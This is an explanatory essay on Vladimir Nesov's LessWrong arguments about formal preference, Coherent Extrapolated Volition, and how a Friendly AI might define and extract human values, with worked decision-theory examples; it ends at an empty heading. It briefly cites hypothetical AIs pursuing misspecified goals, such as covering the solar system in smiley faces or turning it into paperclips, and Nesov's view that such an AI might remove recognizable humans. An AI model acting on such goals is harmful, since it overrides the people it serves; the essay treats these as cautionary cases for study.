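# Vladimir Nesov on preference, metaethics and what Friendly AI should optimize

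## What did Nesov mean by "preference", and do people have one?

Between 2009 and early 2011 Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, developed a view about what a very powerful AI should aim at, much of it in comments replying to people who disagreed. Those comments record what Nesov thought at the time, and by 2011 Nesov had revised part of the view. Nesov still writes on such sites, but about other subjects, such as how much computing power went into training GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

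The view builds on the idea of a Friendly AI, a superintelligent AI that reliably acts on human values. Such an AI is hard to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Yudkowsky, who coined the term Friendly AI, also distinguished what people ask for from what they want in a deeper sense. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. His decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, where the diamond is, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts.

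Coherent Extrapolated Volition, or CEV, extends this to everybody. The AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together", and it acts where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where the extrapolation could come out in several ways, and "muddle" for cases where a person's wishes contradict one another. If there is too much of either, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

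Nesov used "preference", or "formal preference", to mean what a Friendly AI should act on. In a 2010 thread under an advertisement for summer fellowships at the Singularity Institute, Nesov defined it with a thought experiment. You must decide, once and for all time, what to do with the world, and if you decline, the world is rewritten at random. Your answer is your formal preference. Nesov told readers to forget intuitions, emotions and comfort while answering, and denied that formal preference is something a person "has" or "cares about" in the ordinary way.

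Formal preference has to state what should be done at every level of capability, from being able to do anything to being able to do only a little, because nobody knows in advance how much the decider will be able to bring about. A picture of one ideal world would therefore be incomplete. Nesov granted that nobody could write a full answer down. A person's wishes define the answer as far as the person can express it, and the rest is left to chance, which Nesov described as an opportunity to improve the world "lost forever".

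That last step is ambiguous, which matters for everything below. If chance decides what a person's wishes leave open, formal preference may simply have gaps. But if something is lost when chance decides, a better option must already have existed, and the person failed to express it. Nesov usually wrote as if the second reading were true.

A commenter in the same thread objected that formal preference hardly influences what people do from day to day, so it would be much harder to extract from real people than the utility functions of economics, which are numerical rankings inferred from choices. This is a fair description of the idea, since Nesov had deliberately separated preference from behaviour.

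### A world without recognizable humans

Nesov took this idea far in a thread under a post by Phil Goetz, a LessWrong writer, about how much human values differ. Part of the discussion was about what a Friendly AI could do for the losers if people compete for status and somebody always has to lose. Nesov called this exercise "hopelessly anthropomorphic". He argued that we expect a Friendly AI to do something good but don't know in advance which good thing, so stories about life under its care are bound to be wrong. He thought it "quite likely" that a world rebuilt by a Friendly AI would contain no recognizable humans.

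A commenter asked whether such an AI would still deserve the name. Nesov replied that the commenter had the question backwards. "Status quo has no power", so we can't assume that humans should stay unless someone argues for removing them. We have to ask whether, by human preference, keeping recognizable humans is the best use of the available matter. Nesov saw no strong reason to expect that it is, and attributed the usual assumption to a moral intuition that comes easily to people who live in a world full of humans.

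The argument needs two premises. The first is that formal preference covers every possible configuration of matter. If it ranked only the kinds of situation that people have names for (families, cities, careers), the best one would have people in it, because all of them would. The second is that the status quo doesn't win just because the reasons for change are unclear. If it did, humans would survive by default, since nobody has clear reasons for changing to most of the other configurations. With both premises, the human world is one of an enormous number of candidates and gets no advantage from being the current one.

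Even so, they don't justify Nesov's "quite likely". A ranking of all configurations of matter can still put humans at the top. Parents want their own child to flourish and would not accept a better-designed replacement, and a preference could contain a great deal of that kind of attachment to what already exists. The status quo would then carry weight because people value it, which Nesov's premise allows. Nesov was more careful in the next reply in the thread, saying that a world with recognizable humans might be the best one, but that we don't know enough to single it out. The premises support this weaker claim. Yudkowsky did build an advantage for caution into CEV. It takes less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and wishes that present-day people could not understand lose their force as reasons for action sooner than as warnings.

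When another commenter defended talking about human preferences in human terms, Nesov answered that a Friendly AI "doesn't serve humans. It serves human preference", which is a different kind of thing that people have no experience with. Nesov compared this to a spoon, whose atomic structure is not spoon-shaped.

### Stated values as a map

Commenters disputed the size of this gap. One accepted that formal preference differs from the statements people live by ("verbalized preference") but thought personal identity limits the difference, because if you diverge too far from what you are today, you are effectively dead. On this view, a preference is no longer yours if it leads somewhere no version of you could follow.

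Nesov rejected this, saying that formal and verbalized preference have "almost nothing in common". Verbalized preference covers only natural categories, which are clusters of situations that people have actually met. Formal preference also covers arrangements of atoms that fit none of these categories. (Nesov tried separately to solve the ontology problem, which is what "configurations of matter" should mean if physics turns out differently.) Nesov treated "me in the future" as one of the concepts that moral intuition works with. In a strange enough future, the concept refers to nothing, so intuition gives no answer. The lack of an answer does not make such futures worthless or equally good.

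The reply works against anyone who thinks that a future without them must have no value. It is weaker against someone who cares about their own survival and would still care after any amount of reflection, because for that person the limit is a real part of their preference.

A second objection was to comparing verbalized preference to a map. Maps don't normally create the land they describe, but what people say they value helps make them who they are. One commenter described verbalized preference as both a map and a foundation. A foundation doesn't settle every detail of a building, but it limits what can be built on it. On this view, we can still make educated guesses about formal preference, and the guess that it includes humans seems like a good one.

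Nesov answered by comparing moral rules to the laws of physics. In his account, the brain produces moral intuitions about particular cases, and people notice patterns in those intuitions and state them as rules. The rules describe preference but don't determine it, just as Newton's laws in a textbook describe the motion of planets but don't cause it. He considered moral intuition a crude instrument, like the naked eye before microscopes, and hoped that a theory of preference would supply a better one.

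The comparison is weaker than it looks, since people do change in response to the principles they profess. Someone who decides at twenty that animals matter may feel differently about meat at forty. Nesov also answered this objection, by comparing a preference to the program a file contained this morning. Someone may edit the file in the afternoon, or the program may even edit itself, but neither changes what the file contained this morning. Similarly, a person's past statements may have shaped their preference, but they don't alter what that preference is now. This answers the objection for past changes, but it works for future changes only if a person's current preference already determines how they would respond to every argument they might hear later.

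The physics comparison is also hard to reconcile with "almost nothing in common". Newton's laws are extremely accurate for ordinary objects at ordinary speeds, and Nesov conceded that verbalized preference can capture important dimensions of the formal kind. Both remarks fit a more moderate position, that what people say they value is a decent guide in familiar situations but becomes less reliable as situations get stranger. Even this position casts doubt on confident predictions about a world rebuilt from scratch.

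### Does anyone have such a preference?

Earlier commenters had mostly accepted that formal preference exists and argued about what it is like, but a LessWrong user called rwallace did not accept that it exists. Nesov and rwallace argued under an anonymous post, *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, where rwallace began by claiming that the real difficulty is getting machines to understand imprecise instructions. Nesov replied that the AI only has to share our goals and needn't understand them, much as one can copy a program without knowing what it does. After a long digression, in which rwallace compared an agent with a single locked-in goal to a "deranged monomaniacal sociopath", Nesov identified their actual disagreement, which was whether a particular human has a precise preference that ranks all possible states of the world and that the person would be unwilling to modify.

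rwallace thought it clear that no human does. People violate the principles of decision theory all the time, including transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C). They hold themselves to ethical constraints. And they change their preferences in response to experience, argument and social pressure, and even go looking for experiences and arguments likely to change them.

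Nesov admitted the inconsistency and the change, and asked of each, "but is it good?" For Nesov, preference is whatever would answer that question. It has little to do with what people want or like, and even less with what they do. Another user, whpearson, asked whether a religious believer with a fixed preference could stop believing in souls and sign up for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival). Nesov replied that preference is "at the top of meta", meaning that it is what you would want on reflection, with unlimited computing power, which may differ from what you now believe you want. The believer can therefore change their mind about souls while their preference stays the same. Nesov compared this to a computer program, whose code determines what it will do even when nobody can work that out in a finite time.

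rwallace took "is it good?" as a concession. It was not meant as one. Nesov held that agents who are not reflectively consistent, meaning that their values would change as they thought them over, want to become so, or else want to build something that is and that will act on their preference. rwallace offered a one-line disproof: "I don't want to become reflectively consistent" in that sense. But what do you want, Nesov asked. Whatever it is, it amounts to an implicit consistent statement about all of time, and the most general way of granting it is to set up a single lasting power that carries the statement out. rwallace gave an example. I would prefer that people not die, but I wouldn't force anyone to live who chose to die, so I would not wish for a genie that always prevents death. Nesov pointed out that the genie could prevent death conditionally. An AI "can compute its ifs".

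Nesov has the stronger argument on ethical constraints. Someone can care about how an outcome comes about and still have a precise preference, provided that the preference ranks whole histories rather than just end states. Such a ranking can place a future in which everybody lives because somebody forced them to below one in which a few people chose to die.

Intransitivity is harder. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and agrees on reflection that this circle is a fault. To remove it, they must give up one of the three judgments. Giving up the last leaves the order A, B, C. Giving up the first leaves B, C, A, and giving up the second leaves C, A, B. All three orders are consistent and preserve two of the original judgments, yet each puts a different option first. So a person can answer "no, it isn't good" without already having a particular ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia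 of Philosophy, discussing the related case of incomplete preferences, calls a gap "uniquely resolvable" if there is exactly one way to fill it, usually because the person lacked information or hadn't thought enough, and "multiply resolvable" if there are several. Nesov's reply requires a unique resolution, but it gives no reason to rule out several.

The claim about wishes has a similar gap. Even if every wish implies some consistent statement about the future, all of a person's wishes together may not, because they may conflict. A single wish also only divides possible futures into those where it comes true and those where it doesn't, without ranking the futures in either group. rwallace made much the same point near the end, denying having "a unique ranking order for all outcomes", and Nesov never really addressed it. The exchange petered out soon afterwards, with Nesov feeling unable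 to communicate on the topic.

Nesov did address the point directly in another LessWrong thread. A commenter described human preferences as a network of comparisons with gaps and loops, and doubted that there is any single correct way to repair it. Nesov replied that the loops are noise. People give incoherent answers, he said, because the real questions are far too big for them and because they make mistakes, and anyone who notices a mistake of their own would rather not have it treated as correct by definition. That seems right about mistakes people can recognise. The commenter then asked how, even in principle, one tells the noise from the signal, and Nesov had no method to offer.

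There may sometimes be no fact about what a person prefers. *Ethics is not geometry*, also a LessWrong post, uses the finding that people who become paralysed are extremely depressed, and lottery winners very happy, only for a while. The post treats this as a heuristic that helps people get what they prefer, but it could also be called a bias, a failure to register how good or bad one's life has become. The post warns that in many cases we can't say which label is right. Someone who corrects the supposed error ends up with a different preference from someone who leaves it alone. Sotala (2010) raised the worry more generally in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, arguing that one could in principle model a person's preferences with some insanely complex utility function, but that there are infinitely many ways to build the model, which leaves open which one is the person's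 own.

Nesov could accommodate rwallace's remaining remark, about seeking out arguments that change one's values, by writing a condition into the preference: "do what I would endorse after hearing the arguments." This gives a single answer only if the arguments lead to the same conclusion regardless of their order and of whatever else happens along the way. Yudkowsky doubted that they would. He argued that educating Fred, a hunter-gatherer in this version, enough to write a Friendly AI would take years, and that versions of Fred whose histories had diverged through quantum chance would probably write different AIs.

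Nesov did not claim to have proved otherwise. In a branch of the pseudofriendliness thread that Phil Goetz opened, Nesov defined human preference as whatever a human happens to prefer on reflection. Nesov answered the complaint that this was a tautology with "Sane definitions usually are", and added that the definition was fuzzy and that making it mathematical was the whole goal of the theory. Nesov also defended reasoning about a Friendly AI before anyone knows whether one is possible, by analogy with school geometry: assume that you have already drawn the figure, work out what properties it must have, then find a construction and prove that it works. The method is sound and applies equally well to preference, but the last step can fail. Geometers spent centuries looking for a way to trisect any angle with compass and straightedge, and there isn't one. Nesov's replies to rwallace belong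 to the first step, because they assume a unique preference and show, correctly, that inconsistent behaviour doesn't rule it out.

Even if there were more than one reasonable way to straighten out a person's values, we could still define their preference in a weaker sense, as whatever all the reasonable ways agree on. This would be a ranking with gaps but plenty of content. Yudkowsky remarks that Fred, who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, still would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. Presumably every reasonable way of straightening out Fred's values leads to that conclusion, so the weaker definition would be enough to reject the paperclips. It might not be enough to choose the best possible future, because the different ways have the most room to disagree about which future ranks first.

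## How can preference be defined mathematically?

Defining formal preference requires specifying what kind of mathematical object it is, even if nobody can write that object out for a real person. Nesov tried three kinds in 2009 and 2010. He assumed a given list of possible outcomes for the first, but not for the later two.

### Probability and "shouldness"

Decision theorists usually describe a preference with a probability p(x) for each outcome x and a utility u(x), a number for how good x would be. An event A is a set of outcomes, and its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. In *Bayesian Utility* (2009), a short LessWrong post, Nesov rewrote this formula so that probability and utility take similar forms.

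A ranking of events doesn't change if you add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number. So we can make every utility positive and scale them until the products p(x)u(x) add up to 1. Now set q(x) = p(x)u(x). These numbers are positive and add up to 1, just as probabilities do. If P(A) and Q(A) are the totals of p and q over the event A, then

EU(A) = Q(A) / P(A).

Nesov called Q "shouldness". If three outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and utilities 1/2, 1 and 2, their values of q are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The event containing the last two outcomes has Q = 0.75 and P = 0.5, so its expected utility is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, which is also the average of 1 and 2.

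Evidence changes both measures in the same way. If you learn that the first outcome won't happen, Bayes' rule gives the other two probabilities of 1/2 each and shouldness of 1/3 and 2/3. The new ratios are 2/3 and 4/3, which are the old utilities divided by 1.5, so the ranking stays the same.

One commenter objected that the formula only covers actions that eliminate some outcomes, whereas most actions just make some outcomes likelier than others. Nesov replied that each point should be a complete history, which includes the action. Suppose four histories have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the first two end in success, and you act in the first and third. Success has a probability of 0.5 overall but only 0.2 if you act. Acting eliminates the second and fourth histories but leaves both success and failure possible, so the formula covers this kind of action too.

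Nesov said that none of this was new. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, trace the idea to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who in 1965 gave propositions a "desirability", and to Ethan Bolker, who made the theory rigorous in 1967. For Jeffrey and Bolker, desirability is also a ratio of two measures, although the numerator may be negative. Samet and Schmeidler's states of the world already include the decision maker's act and its consequence, much like Nesov's histories.

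P and Q matter only for the ranking they produce, so we can also blend them. Nesov's formula is p′ = αp + (1−β)q and q′ = βq + (1−α)p, with all the new values positive. The ranking stays the same if α + β is greater than 1 and reverses if it is less than 1. The post mistakenly gives the condition for keeping the ranking as α > β. Setting both α and β to 3/4 changes the example as follows.

| Outcome | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
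|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/16 | 5/7 |
| Second | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Third | 1/4 | 2 | 5/16 | 7/5 |

The best outcome is now more likely but less valuable, and the ranking of events is unchanged. Samet and Schmeidler prove more generally that the more optimistic the probabilities that fit a ranking, the smaller the relative gains in utility from reaching better outcomes.

Nesov concluded that there is nothing inherently "epistemic" about P. This holds if we have only one ranking of events. But Samet and Schmeidler also show that if we know how someone ranks events under many different acts, and these rankings satisfy certain consistency axioms, only one pair of probabilities and utilities fits them all, which lets us separate belief from value again.

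We also can't fix arbitrary probabilities and always find utilities that fit a given preference. Suppose you prefer a to b and b to c, and all three are equally likely. Then you must prefer "a or c" to "b or c", because each gives you an even chance of c and a is better than b. Now let the probabilities be 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the utilities 3, 2 and 0. You still prefer a to b and b to c, but "a or c" has expected utility 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, while "b or c" has 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The first is worse because it is more likely to be c. No utilities can produce this ranking if the three outcomes are equally likely.

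Nesov inferred that the prior, the probabilities you start from before any evidence, is part of preference. Some priors are wrong for a given preference, and we can't tell which without knowing the preference. Nesov added that since human values are very complicated, we shouldn't expect a simple prior either.

A commenter pointed out that not every event is an available action. If your only choices are a, b and c by themselves, any prior will work, because you can give the three whatever utilities you need. Nesov agreed that this can happen but thought nothing guaranteed it, and said that we can't settle which events are possible actions "by definition". I think the commenter is right that the argument is limited, since it proves that a preference can rule out some priors but gives no reason to think that human preference rules out the simple ones.

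Another commenter doubted that values are complicated in the relevant sense. The chess computer Deep Blue had an evaluation function with 8,000 parts, but someone could discard them all and build an equally strong machine from the goal of winning at chess. The comparison would be convincing if we could state the human equivalent of winning at chess, but nobody has done so.

In a later comment, Nesov still held that probability is no more objective than utility, but this time he limited the claim to cases where we start from a complete decision algorithm. Someone who starts with a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, as most people surely do, can treat probability as much more of a separate thing.

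Even in 2009, Nesov did not think the two measures solved the problem. He wrote in the comments that he didn't trust any form of expected utility to represent preference, because a solution should also work in a discrete, deterministic setting. The formula is also limited because somebody has to list the outcomes before anyone can assign numbers to them.

### Ranking strategies instead of worlds

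The list is hard to supply because people state their values in terms of what they think the world is made of, and they may be wrong about that. This is the ontology problem. Someone who cares about souls, for example, faces it if souls don't exist.

Nesov thought that the concept of "me in the future" raises the same difficulty. Suppose a teleporter builds a copy of you somewhere else and destroys the original after a delay. You might agree to this beforehand but then, as the original, start to protest. Two people now fit the concept, so the intuition contradicts itself.

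Nesov first sketched a solution in the comments on *The problem of pseudofriendliness*. Two agents have the same preference if they agree on what should be done or thought in each epistemic state, by which he meant the entire state of a mind. The definition doesn't refer to the real world. A commenter objected that it makes everybody's preferences identical, because a person with the whole mind of a paperclipper (an AI that wants only paperclips) would want paperclips, and a paperclipper with that person's mind would want what the person wants. Nesov replied that the person and the paperclipper disagree about what the paperclipper should do in its own state. He accepted that the definition needed technical work, and expected that no general procedure could check whether two agents meet it.

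By April 2010 Nesov had a more formal version, which he called syntactic preference. It treats the agent as a program running on an ordinary computer. A strategy fully specifies how the agent's outputs depend on its inputs, and a syntactic preference is an ordering of strategies. For example, an agent that receives a single bit, 0 or 1, and sends back a single bit has four strategies: always send 0, always send 1, copy the input, or reverse it. One possible syntactic preference puts copying first, then always sending 1, then always sending 0, then reversing. This ordering doesn't depend on what the bits stand for, so no discovery in physics can make it meaningless.

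The second stage reintroduces the world. Logicians interpret a formal theory by choosing a mathematical structure for its symbols to refer to. Nesov proposed to do the same with the ordering of strategies, by placing the agent inside every possible "world program" and restating the ordering as one over what happens in those programs. For example, copying the input to the output is a sensible strategy both in a world program where the input indicates rain and the output opens an umbrella, and in one where the input is a smoke alarm and the output turns on the sprinklers.

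However, the restated ordering compares packages made up of one outcome from each world program. Copying ranks above always sending 1, so the package of a dry umbrella on sunny days and sprinklers that run only when there is smoke ranks above the package of an umbrella that is always open and sprinklers that never stop. We can't tell from this how much of the difference comes from the umbrella and how much from the sprinklers. The weight of each world is implicit in the ordering, which fits Nesov's earlier claim that the prior is part of preference. A syntactic preference therefore may not tell us what a person wants in any one world.

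Nesov discussed the proposal with Wei Dai, the LessWrong writer who had proposed updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent picks the best overall policy and does not discard possibilities that its observations rule out. Dai thought his preferences depended on the ultimate nature of reality. He suspected that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, but he wouldn't know what he preferred until he had worked out exactly what that meant. He asked what would happen if somebody extracted his preferences before then.

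Nesov answered that the designers of a Friendly AI should "be lazy" and leave to the AI any problem it can solve for them. Dai doesn't need to finish his inquiry into the nature of reality, because the AI can continue it the way he would want. The process by which Dai would discover his preference defines that preference, even if nobody has run the process yet.

Dai wondered how this would leave anyone better off. He thought the AI would probably build exact simulations of people, who would then build another Friendly AI to work out their preferences, and so on. Nesov replied that the AI would look for the best strategy according to people's preference, rather than copy what they do. It could find a better strategy than they could, and it would keep the preference from drifting in the meantime. This deals with the regress if Dai's inquiry would reach the same result whichever arguments he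 met first.

Dai also asked how to separate true preferences from the effects of limited computing power and hardware errors. Nesov had concluded only a few days earlier that, because human preference is largely about consequences in the world, an agent that has it will treat its own hardware as part of the world that can go wrong, and will look after it. I don't think this answers Dai's question, which was about faults in the human who supplies the preference, not how an AI that already has the right preference would protect itself from faults.

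Nesov had called the ontology problem a "complete show-stopper" for any preference stated in terms of the real world. Dai suggested two other ways around it. People seem to manage when their picture of the world changes, so we could find out how they translate their values into the new picture and program that into the AI. Or we could work out the correct ontology (his candidate was "all mathematical structures") and translate our preferences into it once. Any physics that turned out to be true would then correspond to some structure we already had preferences about.

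Nesov granted that either might work, since "show-stopper" only meant that somebody has to solve the problem somehow. But he didn't think anyone could say what "all mathematical structures" covers, because any given foundation for mathematics leaves out some of what mathematicians could invent. With programs and strategies, he at least more or less knew what he was working with. Dai complained that he had even less idea how to find the syntactic preference of an arbitrary program, and Nesov admitted that it was unclear what to do next.

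A later approach expresses values in terms of computations, regardless of what physics runs them. In episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP* (2022), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy discusses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses cover only part of the world. For example, a hypothesis might give probabilities for the even-numbered bits of a sequence but none for the odd-numbered ones. The agent then works with a set of probability distributions. Kosoy warns against averaging them into one, because that would lead back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

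Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies this to the ontology problem. The utility function depends on which computations are running and what they output. The agent turns each hypothesis about physics into beliefs about those computations, so a new theory of physics changes its beliefs without requiring its values to be translated. One drawback is a condition called monotonicity, which roughly means that the agent can never count running an extra computation as bad. That is awkward if some computations are experiences of suffering. Somebody also still has to specify which computations are valuable, which is the kind of work Nesov hoped to avoid.

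### Preference as a set of axioms

Syntactic preference ranks strategies but gives an agent no way to find the highest-ranked one. In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, a LessWrong post from later in 2010, Nesov treated decision-making as a search for proofs. "Ambient control" is an agent's control over a fixed mathematical fact that depends logically on the agent's decision.

The agent reasons in a formal theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, with two extra symbols. A stands for the action the agent actually takes and U for the resulting utility. One set of axioms defines A, for instance by describing the agent's program, and a separate set defines U. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "A = X implies U = Y", which Nesov called moral arguments. When its time runs out, it performs the X paired with the highest Y.

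In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, an agent can take only a closed box (action 1) or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000 (action 2). A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. The axioms for U might then be "add 1,000,000 if the predictor's copy outputs 1, and add 1,000 if the program in the room outputs 2".

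These axioms don't mention A, but the agent can prove that both programs give the same output as its own, which is A. It then derives "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000" and "A = 2 implies U = 1,000", and takes only the closed box. Most treatments of a decision problem start with a table of what each action leads to, but here the agent has to discover the table, which Nesov regarded as most of the work.

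In this scheme, preference is the set of axioms that defines U. In an earlier version, a program computed the utility, and a commenter thought that a function would capture preference better, since many different programs compute the same function. Nesov replied that the program takes no inputs and so defines a single constant, and that what matters is how it defines the constant and "not at all what that constant is". In the Newcomb case, for example, the agent ends up with U = 1,000,000. If we replaced the axioms for U with the single axiom "U = 1,000,000", the value would be the same, but the agent could now prove that taking both boxes yields 1,000,000 too, so it would have no reason to choose one action over the other.

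The agent must also not know in advance what it will do. Suppose it has already proved that A = 2. In logic a false premise implies anything, so it can now prove "A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000,000". This utility is higher than in any legitimate moral argument, so the agent performs action 1. But its theory can prove what a program outputs once the program has finished, so the theory proves A = 1 as well as A = 2, which a consistent theory can't do. Knowing U in advance causes the same problem. If the agent knows that U = 1,000,000 and proves "A = 2 implies U = 1,000", then A = 2 implies a contradiction, and the agent can prove that A = 2 leads to any utility.

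So a consistent agent can't prove what it will do while it still has time to act on the proof. This protects it from misleading proofs that an action has a high payoff, but not from misleading proofs that an action has a low one. Suppose the agent somehow proves "A = 1 implies U = 0" before it finds the real argument for action 1, and stops there. It takes both boxes. A = 1 is then false, which makes the implication true, so no contradiction arises even though the agent has lost almost a million dollars. The outcome depends heavily on when the agent stops looking for proofs, and Nesov listed that stopping condition among the open problems.

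In this scheme, the agent works out its utility function. Nesov defined a utility function as a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can prove the value of F(X) for each possible action X. In the Newcomb case, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. The second condition excludes the constant function F(X) = U, which is useless because the agent doesn't know the value of U. Once the agent has F, it no longer needs the axioms that defined U.

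Axioms can define U as any mathematical structure, so it doesn't have to be a number, the output of a program, or a fact about the physical world. The agent only needs a way to tell which possible result is best. This approach is much more general than the 2009 formula, and it avoids the ontology problem as long as somebody can supply the axioms. Nesov left open which formal theory to use and, for the time being, how to get the axioms from a human mind. He later came to see preference as only one part of a decision problem.

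Axioms taken from a real person might well leave U undetermined for some actions, if the person's values have the gaps and conflicts that rwallace described. The agent then could not prove a moral argument for those actions, so under Nesov's rule it would never choose them, however good they might be.

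## How would an AI get human preference, and could anyone check it?

None of these definitions supplies the content of anyone's preference, so something still has to provide the axioms for U or the ordering of strategies. Nesov thought the designers of a Friendly AI should build a method that transfers preference from people to the AI, rather than try to specify the preference themselves. He thought they could do this without knowing what the preference was.

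The comparison with copying a program is relevant here. To run a program on a faster computer, you only have to copy its machine code and make sure the new machine interprets it correctly. You can also translate it into another machine's language and be certain that the new version does the same thing. In *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, Nesov even said that sharing our goals would be enough "even if the machine is at a cockroach level". rwallace replied that such a machine couldn't share our goals, because it would lack the machinery to understand them. Nesov answered that people barely understand their own goals. This is true, and it means a mind can have goals it can't describe, but it doesn't follow that a very simple mind could have ours.

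### What would have to be copied

A commenter under Phil Goetz's post on human values thought the comparison took too much for granted, because copying a program blindly requires already knowing what a program is. The commenter argued that someone who has never heard of an algorithm, and can't tell the computer from the program in the object on the desk, should study the object first.

Nesov replied that such a person should study how computers work in general, rather than how to change the background colour in a word processor. For people, he thought the better analogy was uploading (copying a mind into a computer), which requires knowledge of neurons but not of the beliefs a brain holds. The commenter insisted that we must first learn what values are, which values are possible and why humans have the ones they do. Nesov agreed, saying "Of course". He wanted to leave only the finer detail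 to the machine, and he regarded the mathematical structure of values as an open problem.

Uploading is a strange model for Nesov to choose, though, because an upload reproduces everything, including the mistakes. If a bug makes a chess program give away its queen in one position, a perfect copy will do the same. To build a stronger program with the same goal, you have to know that the goal was to win and that losing the queen was an accident. Nesov wanted the AI to pursue people's preference better than they do themselves, so a faithful copy isn't enough.

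rwallace attacked the comparison from a programmer's experience. Before a compiler (a program that translates other programs) can handle anything complex, its authors have to test and debug it on a series of harder and harder cases. Nesov thought that a well-chosen set of trivial cases would do, and that the translator could then handle a giant program on the first try. The argument became heated. rwallace told Nesov to go and write a serious compiler before continuing, and Nesov retreated to very simple languages such as lambda calculus, a minimal notation for computation.

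For languages like that, Nesov is right. Suppose a language contains only whole numbers, addition and multiplication. If a translator gets every number right, and gets a sum or product right whenever it gets both parts right, then it gets every expression right, even one with a billion terms. So you need to check only a few rules. rwallace answered that nothing in practice is specified well enough for this, "not even pure mathematics", which is an exaggeration. But Nesov also said that real translators mostly fail because nobody has given a clear and correct specification of the languages. Nobody has specified how a brain encodes its preferences either, so we can't tell which small cases would be enough to check.

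### Asking people, or watching them

The commenter who described human preferences as a network of comparisons with gaps and loops took people's answers about what they want to be the data that any theory has to fit. Nesov thought the questions were the problem, because we need to compare entire strategies, which are far too large to put into a question. An agent that receives one bit and sends one back has only four strategies, but an agent that receives ten bits and sends one back has 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. A human life involves far more than ten bits. A question like "Would you rather live in the city or the country?" leaves nearly everything out, and people fill in the rest from their own guesses and understanding of the words.

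Nesov therefore distinguished the answer a person gives from the correct answer. He considered it trivial, at least in theory, to define the answers people give, since physics determines what a person would say to any question. He saw defining the correct answers as a large part of the Friendly AI problem. The commenter asked whether Nesov also believed in an ideal market price that real trading only obscures. Nesov said he didn't understand market prices well enough to judge. It was a good question, because one can hold that a price is whatever buyers and sellers settle on, with no truer price behind it. If preference is like that, removing the noise from people's answers would not reveal a truer preference.

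A comment under a later LessWrong post, *Inferring utility functions*, mentions mathematics that bears on the loops. If the comparisons come with strengths, we can always split them in exactly one way into a circular part and a part that comes from a utility function. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 4 units, B to C by 4, and C to A by 1. The circular part is the average of these, 3 units for each comparison. Subtracting it leaves A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 2, which is a consistent ranking.

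This method doesn't establish the single correct repair that the commenter doubted could exist, because it relies on numerical strengths, which people may not have, and treats every comparison as equally trustworthy. If we fit the utilities by least squares and give the comparison between C and A ten times the weight of the others, the ranking reverses to C, B, A. The mathematics gives a unique answer only after somebody has decided how much to trust each judgment, and the commenter was asking how much to trust them.

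Economists usually infer people's preferences from their choices instead of asking them, and call this revealed preference. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, the thread where Nesov set out the thought experiment about deciding the fate of the world, somebody asked what would be wrong with building an AI on revealed preference. Nesov answered that the AI's preference will determine what happens to the world, so choosing revealed preference means giving it as your answer to the thought experiment. If that's a bad answer, revealed preference is also a bad basis for the AI. Another commenter replied, "Because my revealed preferences suck." This person weighed 150 pounds more than they wanted to and kept overeating, but didn't want everybody in the future to be fat.

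Both replies are reasons why revealed preference is the wrong target, but they don't answer the complaint, made in the same thread, that formal preference is harder to extract because it has so little effect on what people do every day. If it hardly affects behaviour, behaviour is poor evidence of it. The best available reply is that behaviour includes more than eating and shopping. The overweight commenter also wrote a comment regretting the overeating, and someone in another discussion pointed out that approving or disapproving of a behaviour, or of a method for working out people's preferences, can be a decision too. This is evidence of formal preference, but an AI would need a theory of why the regret counts for more than the meals. Nesov didn't have one, so the complaint remains unanswered.

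### Writing the values down

Wei Dai asked why extracting preference should be any easier than stating our values. Nesov answered that the ontology problem could make even a complete written list useless, and that human values are too complex for anyone to write down. Yudkowsky had argued in *Fake Utility Functions* that people have many separate values that don't derive from one another, and that leaving a single one out of a superintelligence could lead to "a fate worse than death". His example was an AI that gives people everything they want except control over their own lives.

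Dai agreed that human preference contains a lot of information but denied that we therefore have to extract it. He gave the example of a person who has all the usual complicated values but would trade everything else for a universe filled with "orgasmium", matter arranged to experience as much pleasure as possible. That person could get what they want by building an AI with one simple goal, and Dai asked how we know that we aren't like that.

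Nesov replied that even if some simplified value would be good enough, we would have no way of knowing which one. Finding out would take a more precise judge of morality than a human being, and if we had one, we wouldn't need the simplified value. This is a strong reply to anyone who proposes to build the orgasmium AI now. But it supports extraction less than Nesov thought. He called extraction the only way to "knowably win", and we could knowably win that way only if we could tell that the extraction had worked.

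The commenter with the network of comparisons had a different reason for settling for less. An AI that reliably produces one good future may never face the hard choices that philosophers argue about, such as whether to torture one person or put a speck of dust in the eyes of an enormous number of people, so the commenter saw no need for it to have an opinion on them. Nesov answered that an algorithm's behaviour depends on what it observes, so whoever designs one is designing behaviour for every possible future. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the behaviour has to be the best available in all of them. A designer could aim for the best outcome in likely futures and an acceptable one in the rest, and Nesov gave no reason to think this would fail.

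### Getting preference out of a mind

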